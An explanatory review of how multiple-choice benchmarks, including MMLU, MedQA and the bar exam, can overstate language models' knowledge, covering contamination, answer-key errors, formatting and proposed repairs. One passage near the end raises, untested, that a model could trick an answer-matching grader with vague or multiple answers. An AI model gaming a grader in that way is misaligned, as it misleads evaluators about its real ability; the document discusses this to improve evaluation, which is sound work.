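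"Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence" compared more than fifty open models, adjusting for the amount of computation used to train each one. On MMLU, models trained after November 2023 scored about 7 points higher than older models trained with the same amount of computation. The difference disappeared when the researchers gave every model the same extra training on multiple-choice questions that were not in the test. The newer models' advantage apparently came from more training on such questions, which the older models could quickly make up. Hardt's proposal to train all models on the same material before ranking them is based on this experiment.

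A second experiment suggests that much of this practice teaches models the multiple-choice format. On ARC and HellaSwag, older and newer models did about equally well when a program compared the probabilities they gave to the full text of each choice. When the models had to answer the same questions with a letter, as on MMLU, the newer ones did better.

These were open models from 2024 or earlier, with at most 70 billion parameters, tested before any tuning for conversation. The leading models of 2026 have probably all had plenty of practice with exam questions, so practice is now less likely to explain why one outranks another, though it may still raise all their scores.

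### Searching the web for the questions

The simplest check for contamination is to look for the questions online. For *BenchMarker*, Balepur and colleagues had a program search Google for each question and its correct answer. GPT-5 then judged whether the results contained the question itself, not just the relevant facts. The program found 45% of a sample of 1,000 MMLU questions. Many of the exam questions that people found by hand were on flashcard and tutoring sites.

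Ten models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, averaged 85% on the MMLU questions that the program found online and 75% on the rest. But on eight of the study's twelve benchmarks, the models scored lower on the questions it found, mostly by a point or two, which makes memory a less likely explanation for the MMLU gap. On TruthfulQA, where the program found 47% of the questions, the models averaged 76% on those and 78% on the others. ARC was the only benchmark besides MMLU with a fair number of questions online and higher accuracy on them, and its gap was 3 points.

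If exposure alone raised scores by 10 points, it should do so on other benchmarks too. Part of the gap on MMLU may exist because widely copied questions are standard textbook ones, which are easier for everybody. MMLU also mixes 57 subjects, and models may have learned the most about those with the most study material online. A fairer comparison would match the two groups of questions by subject and difficulty.

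The search program also makes mistakes. Balepur and colleagues' annotators looked for 229 questions in four search engines, and the program's results matched theirs for only 71% of the questions. When it reported a match, it was right 86% of the time, but its scores imply that it missed more than two fifths of the questions the annotators found. The "unseen" group therefore includes many questions that are online, which would make any real effect look smaller. Conversely, a question that is online today may not have been in a model's training data.

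Estimates also vary a lot with the search tool. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, found only 13.8% of 513 MMLU questions online. They used a stricter rule and a different search service, Tavily, whose results matched the annotators' only 58% of the time in Balepur and colleagues' tests.

Reddy M and Karmakar also estimate that contamination adds about 4 points to MMLU scores. They multiplied the average accuracy by the share of questions found online and by a fixed factor of 0.4 (0.74 × 0.138 × 0.4 ≈ 0.04). They didn't compare accuracy on those questions with accuracy on the rest, so the figure is more an assumption than a measurement.

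The effect, whatever its size, seems to be similar across models. When Balepur and colleagues removed from all twelve benchmarks the questions that the program had found online, the ranking of the ten models didn't change.

### Guessing a hidden part of the question

Researchers can also test a model's memory directly. They show it a question with the correct choice marked and one wrong choice hidden, then ask it to fill in the hidden one. A model can diagnose gout from a description of crystals in a man's joint, but it can't deduce from medical knowledge that the examiner listed osteoarthritis as a wrong choice. Nananukul and Kejriwal cite a 2024 study in which GPT-4 reproduced the hidden MMLU choice word for word 57% of the time. Reddy M and Karmakar tried this with six models and got an average of 14.2%. GPT-4o, a later model than GPT-4, scored 15.6%.

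A model can match the hidden choice exactly without having memorized the question, because it can sometimes infer that choice from the visible ones. If the visible choices are 2, 4 and 8, the hidden one may well be 16. Some MMLU questions ask whether each of two statements is true, so the three visible combinations of "true" and "false" determine the fourth.

Partial matches are even weaker evidence of memorization. Reddy M and Karmakar counted a reply as a partial match if it shared at least half of its words with the hidden choice, which happened 45.8% of the time. Under this rule, a model that guessed "psoriatic arthritis" when the hidden choice was "rheumatoid arthritis" would be counted as showing a sign of memorization.

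Reddy M and Karmakar also hid one long word in the question and asked the models to fill it in. The models succeeded 47.4% of the time, which the researchers compare with a 0.002% chance of picking the right word at random from the whole vocabulary. But language models are trained to predict words from context. Someone who has read about gout could complete "needle-shaped" with "crystals" without having seen the question. The researchers conclude that 72.5% of the questions triggered signs of memorisation, but this figure counts every question on which a model passed either test, so it is a poor estimate of contamination.

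One of their models, DeepSeek-R1, never reproduced a hidden choice or word exactly but had the highest rate of partial matches, 76.6%. The researchers interpret this as a special, distributed kind of memory. A simpler explanation is that their program misread the model's long replies. In the same study, DeepSeek-R1 scored 29% on ordinary MMLU questions, close to what guessing would produce. Yet it answered 93% of Bedi and colleagues' MedQA questions correctly.

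In a separate test, Reddy M and Karmakar reworded 100 MMLU questions. The models averaged 61.5% on the originals, 56.4% on paraphrases, and 54.5% on versions that described the main people or things indirectly instead of naming them. A model that relied on familiar wording would lose points on reworded questions, but indirect descriptions are also harder to follow. GPT-4o, which had written the new versions, did better on the paraphrases than on the originals.

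### Rebuilding the question from its choices

Nananukul and Kejriwal showed twelve models only the four answer choices from each of 2,576 medical questions and asked them to write the question. Claude Sonnet 5 judged whether each generated question tested the same thing as the original. The best models, Qwen 3.7 Plus and GPT-5.6 Luna, produced a matching question for 26.8% and 25.9% of the items, and the weakest, Llama 3.1 8B, did so for 9.3%.

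Every model scored higher on the questions it could rebuild than on the rest. With the choices visible, the models averaged 88.4% on the questions they could rebuild and 81.0% on the others, a difference of 7.4 points. Without the choices, the difference was 14.5 points.

These differences could come from memory, but some questions may simply be easier both to rebuild and to answer. As the choices-only tests showed, a capable model can often infer what a question was about. Nananukul and Kejriwal acknowledge this and ran several checks:

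- They had Claude Opus 5.5 read 120 successful reconstructions, twice and independently. Both readings classed 107 of them as something a model could infer from the choices and textbook knowledge, and 10 as not matching the original after all. Neither found a distinctive detail that only memory could supply. But the prompt had told the models not to invent details about the patient, so remembered details had little chance to appear.
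- They gave each model the first half of 180 questions and asked for the rest, once naming the benchmark and once not. Out of 2,160 attempts of each kind, the models came close to the original wording 10 times with the name and 4 times without it.
- They compared different models on the same question. The odds of a correct answer were only 1.07 times as high for models that had rebuilt the question as for models that had not, a difference well within chance.

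Comparing models on the same question is the most informative, because it removes differences in difficulty. This comparison suggests that the 7.4 points come mostly from easy questions, but it can't distinguish an easy question from a popular one that all twelve models had memorised.

The test with half-questions covers some of that gap. A model that had memorised a question from a flashcard site should be able to continue it even if the prompt doesn't name the benchmark, but almost no models did. The test could still miss a model that remembers an answer but can't recite the question.

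Memory also doesn't seem to explain why larger models score higher than smaller ones. Nananukul and Kejriwal looked at the questions that the larger model in each pair got right and the smaller one got wrong. On average, the larger models could rebuild these questions 6.5 points less often than their other questions.

The share of questions that a model both rebuilt and answered correctly ranged from 6.9% for Llama 3.1 8B to 25.2% for Qwen 3.7 Plus. Nananukul and Kejriwal regard these as the only questions that memory could account for. That goes a little too far, because a model may recall an answer when it sees the full question even if it can't rebuild the question from four drug names. But the models would surely have answered most of the rebuilt questions correctly without remembering them.

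### Exams written after the models

New exams avoid most of these problems, because a model can't have memorised questions written after it was trained. García-Hidalgo and colleagues used Spanish specialist-training exams that were new in January 2026. They tested GPT-5.2 at three levels of reasoning effort and three Claude 4.5 models (Opus, Sonnet and Haiku), each with a neutral prompt and an "expert" one. Each of these twelve configurations answered every valid question once.

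All of these models were released before the January exams. Anthropic's version labels date Sonnet 4.5 to September 2025 and Haiku 4.5 to October. Opus 4.5 came out in November and GPT-5.2 in December. A model's training data ends before its release, so none of them can have seen the exams in training.

The best configuration scored 94.8%, and all twelve agreed on the right answer to about 81% of the questions. The best score on MedQA, whose questions have been public since 2020, is 94.7%. The difference between these scores can't measure contamination, because they come from different models and the two exams may not be equally hard. But the first result shows that a model can score about 95% on a medical exam without having seen the questions.

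A new exam may still contain close copies of old questions. *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026), a collection of Taiwanese exam questions, reports 31,312 groups of duplicates, some with copies printed in different years. Earlier Spanish exam papers and preparation courses may also contain questions much like those in the January 2026 exam. Nor can an exam's date rule out that a model has practised on medical questions in general.

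García-Hidalgo and colleagues also compared which questions were hard for the models and which were hard for human candidates. The correlation was only 0.40, compared with 0.63 in a simulation where the models had the same weaknesses as people but were better across the board. The exam was new, so most of the mismatch must have a cause other than memory. An unusual pattern of errors is therefore not in itself a sign of contamination, although a model could find a very hard question easy if it had seen the answer.

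Comparing an older benchmark with a newer one can also mislead, because the newer questions may be harder. MedBullets consists of questions posted since April 2022, and Nananukul and Kejriwal's models all scored lower on it than on MedQA, by 5.5 to 16.2 points. Qwen 3.7 Plus rebuilt 29.4% of the MedBullets questions and 30.3% of the MedQA ones, so by this measure the newer questions were about as familiar. The lower scores are probably due to harder questions rather than less exposure to them.

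### What wrong answer keys reveal

Errors in a benchmark's answer key provide another way to check whether a model has memorised the answers. Suppose the key for the gout item wrongly gave C, rheumatoid arthritis. A model that had memorised the key would answer C and get the point, while one that relied on medical knowledge would answer B and lose it.

EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) reports a study by Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder, who gave 5,406 MMLU questions to twelve models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. On 69 questions, all twelve models chose the same answer, which differed from the key. The key was wrong on 63 of these questions, and the other six remain unresolved. The models' shared answer was right on 61.

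One of the 63 questions asks what happens to American net exports and GDP when someone in the United States buys an entertainment system made in China. According to the answer key, both fall. All twelve models answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same. This is the standard textbook answer, because the purchase adds to consumption exactly what it subtracts from net exports.

This is good evidence that the models weren't reciting the key on those questions. But Yue and Vance selected the 69 cases because every model disagreed with the key, which excluded any case in which a model repeated the key's error. A fairer sample is the 85 wrong keys in their data that experts had already corrected for MMLU-Redux, a revised version of the benchmark. All twelve models agreed on an answer other than the key in only 34 of those. In the other 51, some models may have repeated the wrong key,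 or the models may have disagreed about the right answer. Counting the models that chose the wrong key in those 51 cases would test memory better than the 63 errors in the headline.

Wrong answer keys also can't show whether a model has memorised the websites that the questions came from, only whether it has memorised the benchmark's own files. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), which introduced MMLU-Redux, describes questions for which the original source gives B as the answer but MMLU records C. A model that had memorised the source would answer B and appear to have worked out the answer for itself.

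Models repeat published errors when they have no way to work out the truth. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) tested five models on 59 questions about texts that officials had published with a mistake and later corrected. The models were not shown the texts. In 57% of the answers, they gave neither version. When they did give one, it was the mistaken version 45% of the time. For example, all five models answered that a certain safety test for plastics in contact with food is optional, as in the first published text of an EU regulation. The corrected text makes the test mandatory.

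A model may be able to work out what an import does to GDP, but reasoning can't reveal whether a regulation makes a test mandatory. For questions that only ask for a fact, such as a legal deadline or the setting of a particular firewall, the model may depend entirely on memory. Wrong answer keys on questions like the one about GDP are therefore weak evidence about these factual questions.

Nananukul and Kejriwal looked for wrong answer keys in their medical questions. All twelve models missed the same 107 of the 3,076 questions, and on 94 of those at least eight models chose the same answer. Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed the keys for the 107 questions, with a second pass to defend them, and faulted 65. It classified 18 as plainly wrong, one as outdated, and the other 46 as ambiguous or no better than another choice. No doctor has checked these judgments.

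The review also covered 60 of the questions on which all twelve models' answers matched the answer key. If the models had memorised many wrong answers from the key, some should have appeared in this sample, but the reviewer found none. With only 60 questions, the key could still be wrong on up to about 5% of such questions, and a reviewer trained on similar data might share the same errors. Still, the result is some evidence that the models' points on medical exams don't come from memorised mistakes.

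Faulty answer keys tend to lower the scores of strong models. When Nananukul and Kejriwal removed all 125 questions with doubtful keys, every model's accuracy rose by two to three points. Accuracy was bound to rise somewhat, because their review concentrated on questions that leading models had missed or disagreed about.

### How much each kind of exposure adds

The results on rebuilt questions allow a rough estimate of how much memory adds to medical scores. The twelve models averaged 82.3% on all the questions and 81.0% on those they couldn't rebuild. If memory explained the whole difference, it would add 1.3 points to the score and, by the same calculation, 2.5 points when the choices are hidden. On MMLU, Balepur and colleagues' ten models averaged 79% overall and 75% on the questions that the search didn't find, a difference of about 4 points.

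These estimates are inflated if familiar questions are also easier, and reduced if the tests miss questions the models have seen. They also don't separate exact copies from close ones, since a web search or a reconstruction can pick up either. The estimated gains are still small compared with the 31 points that the medical models lost when they couldn't see the answer choices. The high scores on the new Spanish exams also suggest that remembering particular questions adds little to the strongest models' medical scores.

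An individual model could gain far more if its developer trained it on the test. When Cao and colleagues deliberately did this with LLaMA-2 7B, its choices-only score in those subjects roughly doubled. The small effects in mainstream models therefore don't rule out a large effect in an unfamiliar model with a surprisingly high score.

The medical estimates may also be too low for other professions. The questions in CyberCertBench come from exam-preparation websites, so they are especially likely to be in a model's training data, and many require facts about one company's products that a model can't work out by reasoning. None of the reconstruction tests covered cybersecurity or law.

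General practice probably raises scores more than memory of particular questions does, but its effect on today's best models is unknown. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues measured a 7-point difference between older and newer models, but the older ones had presumably had some practice too. To measure the full effect on a model such as GPT-5.2, researchers would need a copy that had never practised on exam questions. A newly written exam doesn't solve this problem, because practice also helps with new questions.

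## Easy questions, answer formatting and low pass marks

Practice on exam-style questions also teaches a model to answer in the form the test requires. The model has to match each choice to its letter and put one letter where the scoring program will find it. This takes no medical or legal knowledge, but a model that does it badly loses points on questions it could have answered. Learning the format therefore raises the model's score without adding to its professional knowledge. Easy questions and low pass marks can also make a result look more impressive than the knowledge behind it.

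### Giving one letter in the right form

Early large language models often had trouble matching an answer to its letter. Molfese and colleagues trace this finding to a 2023 study by Joshua Robinson, Christopher Rytting and David Wingate, who called the skill symbol binding. A model that lacks it may correctly identify a patient's illness as gout but choose the wrong letter, or change its answer when the choices are reordered.

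By 2025 even small models seldom matched an answer to the wrong letter. Molfese and colleagues had four people read 1,000 replies from eight small models, and they found this mistake in only two. Another 56 replies gave no usable answer for other reasons. Of these, 15 reached the researchers' length limit and 23 contradicted themselves. One model explained that most Venus figurines (prehistoric carvings of women) come from Europe, and then answered "B. Africa".

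A model's score can vary widely with the prompt and with how researchers read its replies. Llama 2 7B scored 37.7% on MMLU-Redux when it reasoned first and a program searched its replies for set phrases. It scored 43.7% when xFinder, a language model trained to extract answers, replaced that program, and 49.5% with five solved examples in the prompt and probability scoring. Five examples can hardly teach a model much about 57 subjects, so most of that 12-point range must come from the format. Llama 2 7B was an extreme case, and the average over all eight models ranged only from 57.6% to 60.7%.

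A strict answer format can also hide ability. On science and mathematics questions, the eight models averaged 43.6% when told to give only a letter and 47.2% when allowed to reason first. On humanities questions they averaged 55.0% either way, presumably because those questions depend more on recall. Scoring with the phrase-searching program hid most of the gain from reasoning, because the program found no answer in 11.3% of the science and mathematics replies.

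Using a language model to extract the answers avoids many of these misses, but the model may use its own knowledge. Molfese and colleagues tested xFinder, one such model, on replies they had written to list all the choices and state that one was correct, without indicating which. xFinder should have reported that there was no valid answer. On MMLU-Redux, its larger version named a letter for 59% of these replies, and 68% of those letters were correct, so it had apparently answered the questions itself. It also accepted about 98% of 1,000 replies that reasoned towards one answer and then named another. Real replies are seldom this confused, so the effect on ordinary scores is probably small.

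The leading models of 2026 probably lose few points to formatting. The problem matters more when comparing an old or small model with a newer one, because part of the apparent progress may be better formatting.

### Questions that every model gets right

Nananukul and Kejriwal tested twelve models on 3,076 medical questions, and all twelve answered the same 1,448 (47.1%) correctly. The twelve included MedGemma 4B, the smallest, and Llama 3.1 8B, a 2024 model with the lowest overall score.

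Questions that every model can answer raise every score and hide differences between models. Suppose an exam has 100 questions, and every model can answer 50 of them. Model A also gets 40 of the other 50 right, and model B gets 20. They score 90% and 70%, so both look fairly competent. On the other 50 questions alone, they score 80% and 40%, a gap twice as large.

Something similar happens on MedQA, where all twelve models answered 668 of the 1,273 questions correctly. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 94.7% and Llama 3.1 8B scored 67.5%. Without those 668 questions, their scores would be about 89% and 32%. This comparison is a little unfair to Llama, because it answered all the removed questions correctly, including many by lucky guesses.

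Models score almost the same on PubMedQA, where they read a summary of a medical study and answer the study's question with "yes", "no" or "maybe". Llama 3.1 8B scored 77.8% and GPT-5.6 Luna 78.0%. On MedBullets practice cases, the same two models scored 57.4% and 89.1%. PubMedQA may depend more on careful reading than on medical knowledge, but its 500 questions still count towards each model's overall score.

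The questions that separate the models make up 49% of the total, since only 3.5% were too hard for every model, though Nananukul and Kejriwal describe them as a narrow band. The benchmarks can still distinguish a weak model from a strong one, but they are much less useful for distinguishing the four leading models, whose margins of error overlap on all four benchmarks.

Correct answers to easy questions are not evidence of specialist knowledge. Licensing exams include these questions because a board has to catch candidates who lack the basics, and a model that missed them would be a poor choice for a hospital.

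Keppler and colleagues gave questions from cybersecurity exams to three very small models, each with 3 or 4 billion parameters, and called a question easy if at least two of them answered it correctly. The table shows how many questions were easy on each exam and how larger models did on the full set, against a pass mark of 80%.

| Exam | What it covers | Easy questions | Results on all questions |
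|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco | General networking and security | 109 of 200 | Top models consistently pass |
| Fortinet ICS/SCADA | Basic ideas in industrial security | 29 of 43 | Many top models pass |
| ISA/IEC 62443 | A formal security standard | 24 of 53 | One model passes, with 81% |
| Fortinet NSE | Setting up one company's products | 55 of 141 | None passes; the best score is 62.4% |

Half of the questions were easy by this definition. That is probably an overestimate, because if three models guessed blindly on a four-choice question, at least two would be right about 16% of the time. But the easy questions clearly raised the scores of weaker models. When Keppler and colleagues removed them, the best models lost little, while Qwen2.5 7B lost 25 points. Ministral 3B fell from 62% to 18%, but a large fall was inevitable because it was one of the three models used to identify the easy questions.

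The table also shows scores falling as the exams become more specialised. The leading models had perfect or nearly perfect scores on two general computer security benchmarks, but none of them came close to passing the exam on configuring a Fortinet firewall. An employer who relied on the general scores might wrongly expect the models to be good at that task. Keppler and colleagues suggest that the web contains plenty of general security material but relatively little about proprietary products and formal standards.

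Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the only model to pass ISA/IEC 62443, and one more mistake would have made it fail. Its score corresponds to 43 correct answers out of 53, the fewest that reach the 80% pass mark.

Keppler and colleagues also had GPT-5 describe what made questions easy or hard. According to GPT-5, the easy ones mostly asked for basic facts, such as what an acronym stands for or which port a service uses by default, while the hard ones required knowing a particular company's commands or the exact terms of a standard. This is plausible, but the descriptions did not help much to predict difficulty. When GPT-5 used them to sort new questions into easy, medium and hard, it scored about 39% on a measure where random sorting would score 33%.

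### What a pass mark means

The human pass mark of 60% on MedQA is low. By the guessing formula, a model can reach it by knowing about 47% of the answers. A model that could answer only the 668 questions that all twelve models got right, and guessed at random on the rest, would average about 64% and pass. The pass mark on MedMCQA is 50%, which a model can reach by knowing a third of the answers.

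Exam boards can accept low multiple-choice marks because human candidates also have to show other skills. Bommarito and Katz note that 58% to 62% on the bar exam's multiple-choice section is enough to pass in many American states, but only for someone who also does adequately on the essays and the practical task. Applying that pass mark to a language model's multiple-choice score leaves out these other requirements.

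The expert score of 87% on MedQA is a more demanding standard. Eight of the twelve models in the main comparison exceeded it, including all six of the larger ones. A model's score is therefore much more informative than whether it passed.

### GPT-4 and the bar exam

The best-known dispute over comparing models with people concerns OpenAI's 2023 claim about how GPT-4 ranked against human test-takers on a simulated Uniform Bar Exam, which many American states use to license lawyers. OpenAI put GPT-4's score of 298 out of 400 at about the 90th percentile, and GPT-3.5's score of 213 at about the 10th.

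A percentile depends on who else took the exam. Eric Martínez, a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology with a law degree from Harvard, traced the 90th percentile to approximate figures from Illinois's February exams. Most people who sit the exam in February have already failed it in July, and they tend to score lower than people taking it for the first time. In *Re-Evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance*, Martínez compared the same GPT-4 score with other groups:

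| Comparison group | Percentile on the whole exam | Percentile on the essays |
|---|---|---|
| July test-takers | 68th | 48th |
| First-time test-takers | 62nd | 42nd |
| People who passed | 48th | 15th |

The July figures come from actual exam results. The other two rows are estimates based on assumptions about how scores are distributed, so they are less certain.

Martínez told the New York State Bar Association that first-time test-takers seem to be the most accurate comparison. But NYSBA's *Why ChatGPT-4's Score on the Bar Exam May Not Be So Impressive* quotes him as preferring the people who passed if the percentile is meant to show how GPT-4 compares with a practising lawyer. Compared with people who passed, GPT-4 was slightly below the middle on the whole exam and near the bottom on the essays.

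The bar exam's multiple-choice section made GPT-4 look much stronger than the essays did. According to the corrected figures in *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'*, it ranked at the 86th percentile of July test-takers on multiple choice and the 48th on the essays. Among first-time test-takers, it ranked at the 79th and 42nd percentiles, respectively. A benchmark made only from the multiple-choice questions would have left out the essays, where GPT-4 was weakest.

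Accounts differ on where GPT-4's 90th-percentile figure came from. VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?* attributes the comparison with Illinois's February 2019 exam to the researchers who first examined GPT-4's performance, and reports that they reject Martínez's conclusion. Fast Company Middle East reports that those researchers never gave a percentile and that OpenAI may have inferred it. Either way, the choice of comparison group changes the result by more than 20 percentile points.

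Martínez also found it suspicious that the percentile rose much more from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 on the bar exam than on similar exams, such as the LSAT. One possible reason is that most candidates' scores are close together, so a model can overtake a large share of them with a moderate improvement. GPT-4 scored 85 points higher than GPT-3.5 on a 400-point scale, but its percentile rose by 80.

*A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* accepts that GPT-4's score crossed the passing threshold for humans, but corrects the claim that the model had done better than nine in ten aspiring lawyers. Later models are much stronger.

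### Getting the same question right every time

Exam benchmarks usually ask a model each question once. A model that answers correctly may still get the question wrong when asked again or when someone phrases it differently. A clinic that uses a model to answer the same kind of question hundreds of times needs to know how often the model will get it wrong.

Google DeepMind released a benchmark for this kind of reliability on 24 November 2026. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes its 544 simple questions, which most people can answer without special knowledge. For one question, the model has to look at a picture of coffee mugs and count those at the front with no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four closely related versions. On the strictest measure, a model passes a family only if it answers all four versions correctly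 on each of four attempts, which makes 16 correct answers.

The five best of the 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single attempt. On the strictest measure, they passed 85.8% of the families on average. Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, names OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as the leader, with 92.4%. The lowest result in Kelly and colleagues' main comparison of 12 models was 18.6%, though that model could nearly always get a family right when allowed several tries.

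Rojas concludes that the best model still fails about one easy question in 13. That conclusion makes GPT-6.2 Astra sound less reliable than it is, because one wrong answer out of 16 fails a whole family. Kelly and colleagues also chose their starting questions partly because at least one of five earlier models had got them wrong at least once in four attempts, so a random set of easy questions would have produced fewer failures.

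Most of the failures also have little to do with written exams. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports that 316 of the 544 questions include a picture and that mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. The benchmark shows that a high score on single attempts can hide inconsistency, but not how inconsistent a model would be on the bar exam.

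The results suggest that models' mistakes are not spread evenly. If a model had a 97% chance of getting each question right, independently of the others, it would get 16 in a row right only 61% of the time. The five best models did much better than that, so their mistakes must be concentrated in certain families of questions.

Two models that both score 95% on a medical exam can fail in different ways. One might always miss the same 5% of questions, while the other has a 95% chance of getting each question right. If each took the exam four times, the consistent model would get 95% of the questions right all four times, and the erratic one only about 81%. A doctor might get better answers from the erratic model by asking it several times and taking the most common answer. Repeating the question wouldn't help with the consistent model, so the doctor would need to know which subjects not to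 ask it about.

One run of an exam can't distinguish these two models. Nananukul and Kejriwal, like Keppler and colleagues, also set the models' temperature to zero. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each token, so this setting makes scores easier to reproduce but hides some of the variation users would see at ordinary settings.

Some indirect evidence suggests that models' mistakes on medical exams are more than random slips. When Nananukul and Kejriwal combined different models by majority vote, the best combination, picked with hindsight, scored 89.4%, compared with 88.3% for the best single model. If the leading models' errors had been independent, voting should have removed many more of them. The models must often have missed the same questions, some of which had doubtful answer keys.

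## Ways to repair multiple-choice tests

Hiding the answer choices is the most direct way to repair an exam benchmark because it prevents lucky guesses and removes any cues in the choices. But someone then has to mark what the model writes. Other repairs keep the choices and change when the model sees them, how answers are scored, or where the questions come from. Several of these repairs have introduced new faults.

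### Answer matching

Answer matching leaves the marking to a second language model, the matcher, as Nananukul and Kejriwal did with their medical questions. Chandak and colleagues use it as follows:

1. The researchers keep only questions that are clear without their choices and have a single correct answer.
2. The tested model sees the stem and writes an answer.
3. The matcher sees the stem, the written answer and the choice that the benchmark records as correct. It reports whether the written answer matches the recorded one.
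4. The score is the percentage of answers that match.

The matcher's prompt instructs it to check only whether a response covers everything in the recorded answer, not whether the response is correct. A response may be more specific than the recorded answer ("Labrador" for "dog"), but a number must be within 1% of the recorded one.

Chandak and colleagues first tried several ways of marking Qwen2.5 7B on the hard MATH problems and compared them with the verdicts of a program, which can check written answers exactly. Their measure of agreement was Scott's π, which corrects for chance:

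π = (P_o − P_e)/(1 − P_e)

P_o is the share of questions on which two markers agree, and P_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. Two markers who each accept half the answers would agree by chance half the time. If they agree on 90% of questions, π is (0.9 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.8.

| Way of marking | π |
|---|---|
| Answer matching, with DeepSeek V3 as the matcher | 0.98 |
| Answer matching, with Qwen3 1.7B as the matcher | 0.97 |
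| DeepSeek V3 as a judge that doesn't see the recorded answer | 0.72 |
| Showing the tested model each choice separately, to accept or reject | 0.43 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Comparing the probabilities of each choice's full text | 0.07 |

The 0.26 for ordinary multiple choice means that picking the right choice was a poor sign that the model could solve the same problem unaided. The multiple-choice and unaided results disagreed on roughly a third of the problems.

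Showing each choice separately gave an average accuracy of about 50%, close to the 52% from answer matching. But its π of 0.43 implies that it misgraded more than a quarter of the problems, with wrong answers marked right and right answers marked wrong mostly cancelling out in the average. Answer matching misgraded only 1% or 2% of the problems, even with a very small matcher.

Mathematical answers are unusually easy to compare, so Chandak and colleagues also tested the method on MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond, where many answers are in words. Two of the researchers separately graded about 800 responses on each benchmark, using web searches and calculators. On questions both considered suitable, the best matchers agreed with a human grader about as well as the two humans agreed with each other. Judges that weren't given the recorded answer did worse, and more than 80% of the errors of the leading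 ones came from accepting wrong answers.

The human graders also relied on the recorded answer, because few people could mark questions in so many subjects without it. Their agreement with the matchers shows that a matcher can compare a response with the recorded answer as well as a careful person can. It doesn't show that the recorded answer is right, so answer matching doesn't fix errors in the answer key.

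*Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports similarly high agreement between automatic and human marking. Three models voted on whether each written answer matched the recorded one. On a sample of 200 responses, their verdict agreed with the majority of human annotators 95.3% of the time. Any two annotators agreed with each other 91.9% of the time.

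Chandak and colleagues compared the cost of testing 17 models and found that answer matching with DeepSeek V3 cost no more than multiple choice. It could cost less with Llama 4 Scout, the matcher that agreed best with the human graders. Most of the cost comes from the tested model's output, and models write more when they can see the choices. These figures don't include the human work of selecting suitable questions.

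### What answer matching leaves out

Selecting questions that work without their choices removed more than half of MMLU-Pro. DeepSeek V3 first rated about 12,000 questions on this criterion, and about 5,500 passed. Human graders then checked 800 of those and kept 493. If that sample is typical, about 28% of the benchmark is usable without choices, although the first filter was strict and probably discarded some usable questions.

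Researchers can rewrite unsuitable questions instead of dropping them, but rewriting introduces errors. Liu and colleagues had language models turn multiple-choice questions into open questions and other formats, then had other models review each result. Human annotators found that 8.3% of a sample no longer had the original answer. Chandak and colleagues expect writing new questions with short, indisputable answers to be easier than writing better distractors.

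Answer matching also doesn't work for every task. If a question has several different correct answers, the key must include all of them, and a summary or a mathematical proof can be correct without resembling the reference answer.

Nobody tested whether a model could trick the matcher, for instance by giving a vague answer or several answers. The prompt may make this easier, because it instructs the matcher to accept answers that contain additional correct information but not to assess correctness. A model that wrote "gout or septic arthritis" might therefore get the point. Chandak and colleagues suggest publishing a multiple-choice score alongside the matched one, which would make a model that did well only with the matcher look suspicious.

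### Reasoning before the choices appear

A compromise is to hide the choices while the model works out its answer and use them only for marking. *A, B, C, or Stable?* (2026) describes a version where the model first writes a short answer from the question alone. A language model then sees the question, this answer and the choices, and picks the choice that fits best.

A two-step format stops the tested model from working backwards from the choices. It also works for some questions that can't be used with answer matching. Raman and colleagues use a similar format for the law questions that their grading program can't mark.

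As with Fang and colleagues' judge, a wrong answer can still earn the point, because the matcher's instructions are to pick the closest choice even when the written answer is imperfect or incomplete. A model that diagnosed pseudogout in the man with the painful toe would probably get credit for gout. The matcher also sees the question and all the choices, so it may answer the question itself, as the answer-extraction model xFinder did in earlier tests.

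If the tested model picks the choice itself, a reasoning model can start reasoning again once it sees the list. Raman and colleagues found that sometimes replacing the right answer with "none of the above" reduced how much models gained from seeing the choices, because they could no longer rely on elimination. Harder distractors didn't reliably reduce this gain, and they increased it for some models.

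### Grading the explanation

Tests can also keep the choices but ask the model to justify its answer, and mark the justification too. Balepur and colleagues, in their 2025 case for reform, give the example of a model asked what heat, light and sound are all forms of. It picks "fuel", but its explanation correctly calls them forms of energy. Ordinary marking would record only a wrong answer, while marking the explanation shows that the model knew the fact and could earn it partial credit. If a model picked the right answer but explained it poorly, marking the explanation would show that ordinary marking had given it too much credit.

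*Rethinking MCQ Benchmarks* reports a test of 21 models on GPQA and on 500 questions about Amazon's cloud-computing services. The models had to pick the right choice and justify their verdict on every choice. Scores were 10 to 45 points lower than when only the final answer was marked.

Scores had to fall because the stricter test can only take points away. A model might diagnose gout for the right reason and still lose the point by misdescribing osteoarthritis. The drop is therefore an upper limit on how many of the original points came from lucky guesses or bad reasoning, and the true number may be far lower.

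Explanations are also harder to mark than letter choices. The marker has to check the facts and the logic, and Balepur and colleagues note that models' explanations can be convincing even when they are wrong. An explanation also may not reflect how the model chose its answer. Requiring explanations gives up much of the cheap, objective marking that made multiple choice attractive.

### Penalties and stated confidence

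Balepur and colleagues also recommend scoring rules that discourage guessing. With negative marking, a wrong answer loses points and a blank scores zero. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses *c* points, a test-taker with probability *p* of being right gains *p* − *c*(1 − *p*) points on average by answering. Answering raises the expected score only when *p* is greater than *c*/(1 + *c*).

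On a four-choice test, the traditional correction for guessing subtracts a third of a point for each wrong answer, so answering raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right is above 25%. Anyone who can rule out one wrong option therefore still gains, on average, by guessing. A penalty of one point raises the threshold to 50%, and a penalty of three points raises it to 75%, which may be closer to what a hospital would want.

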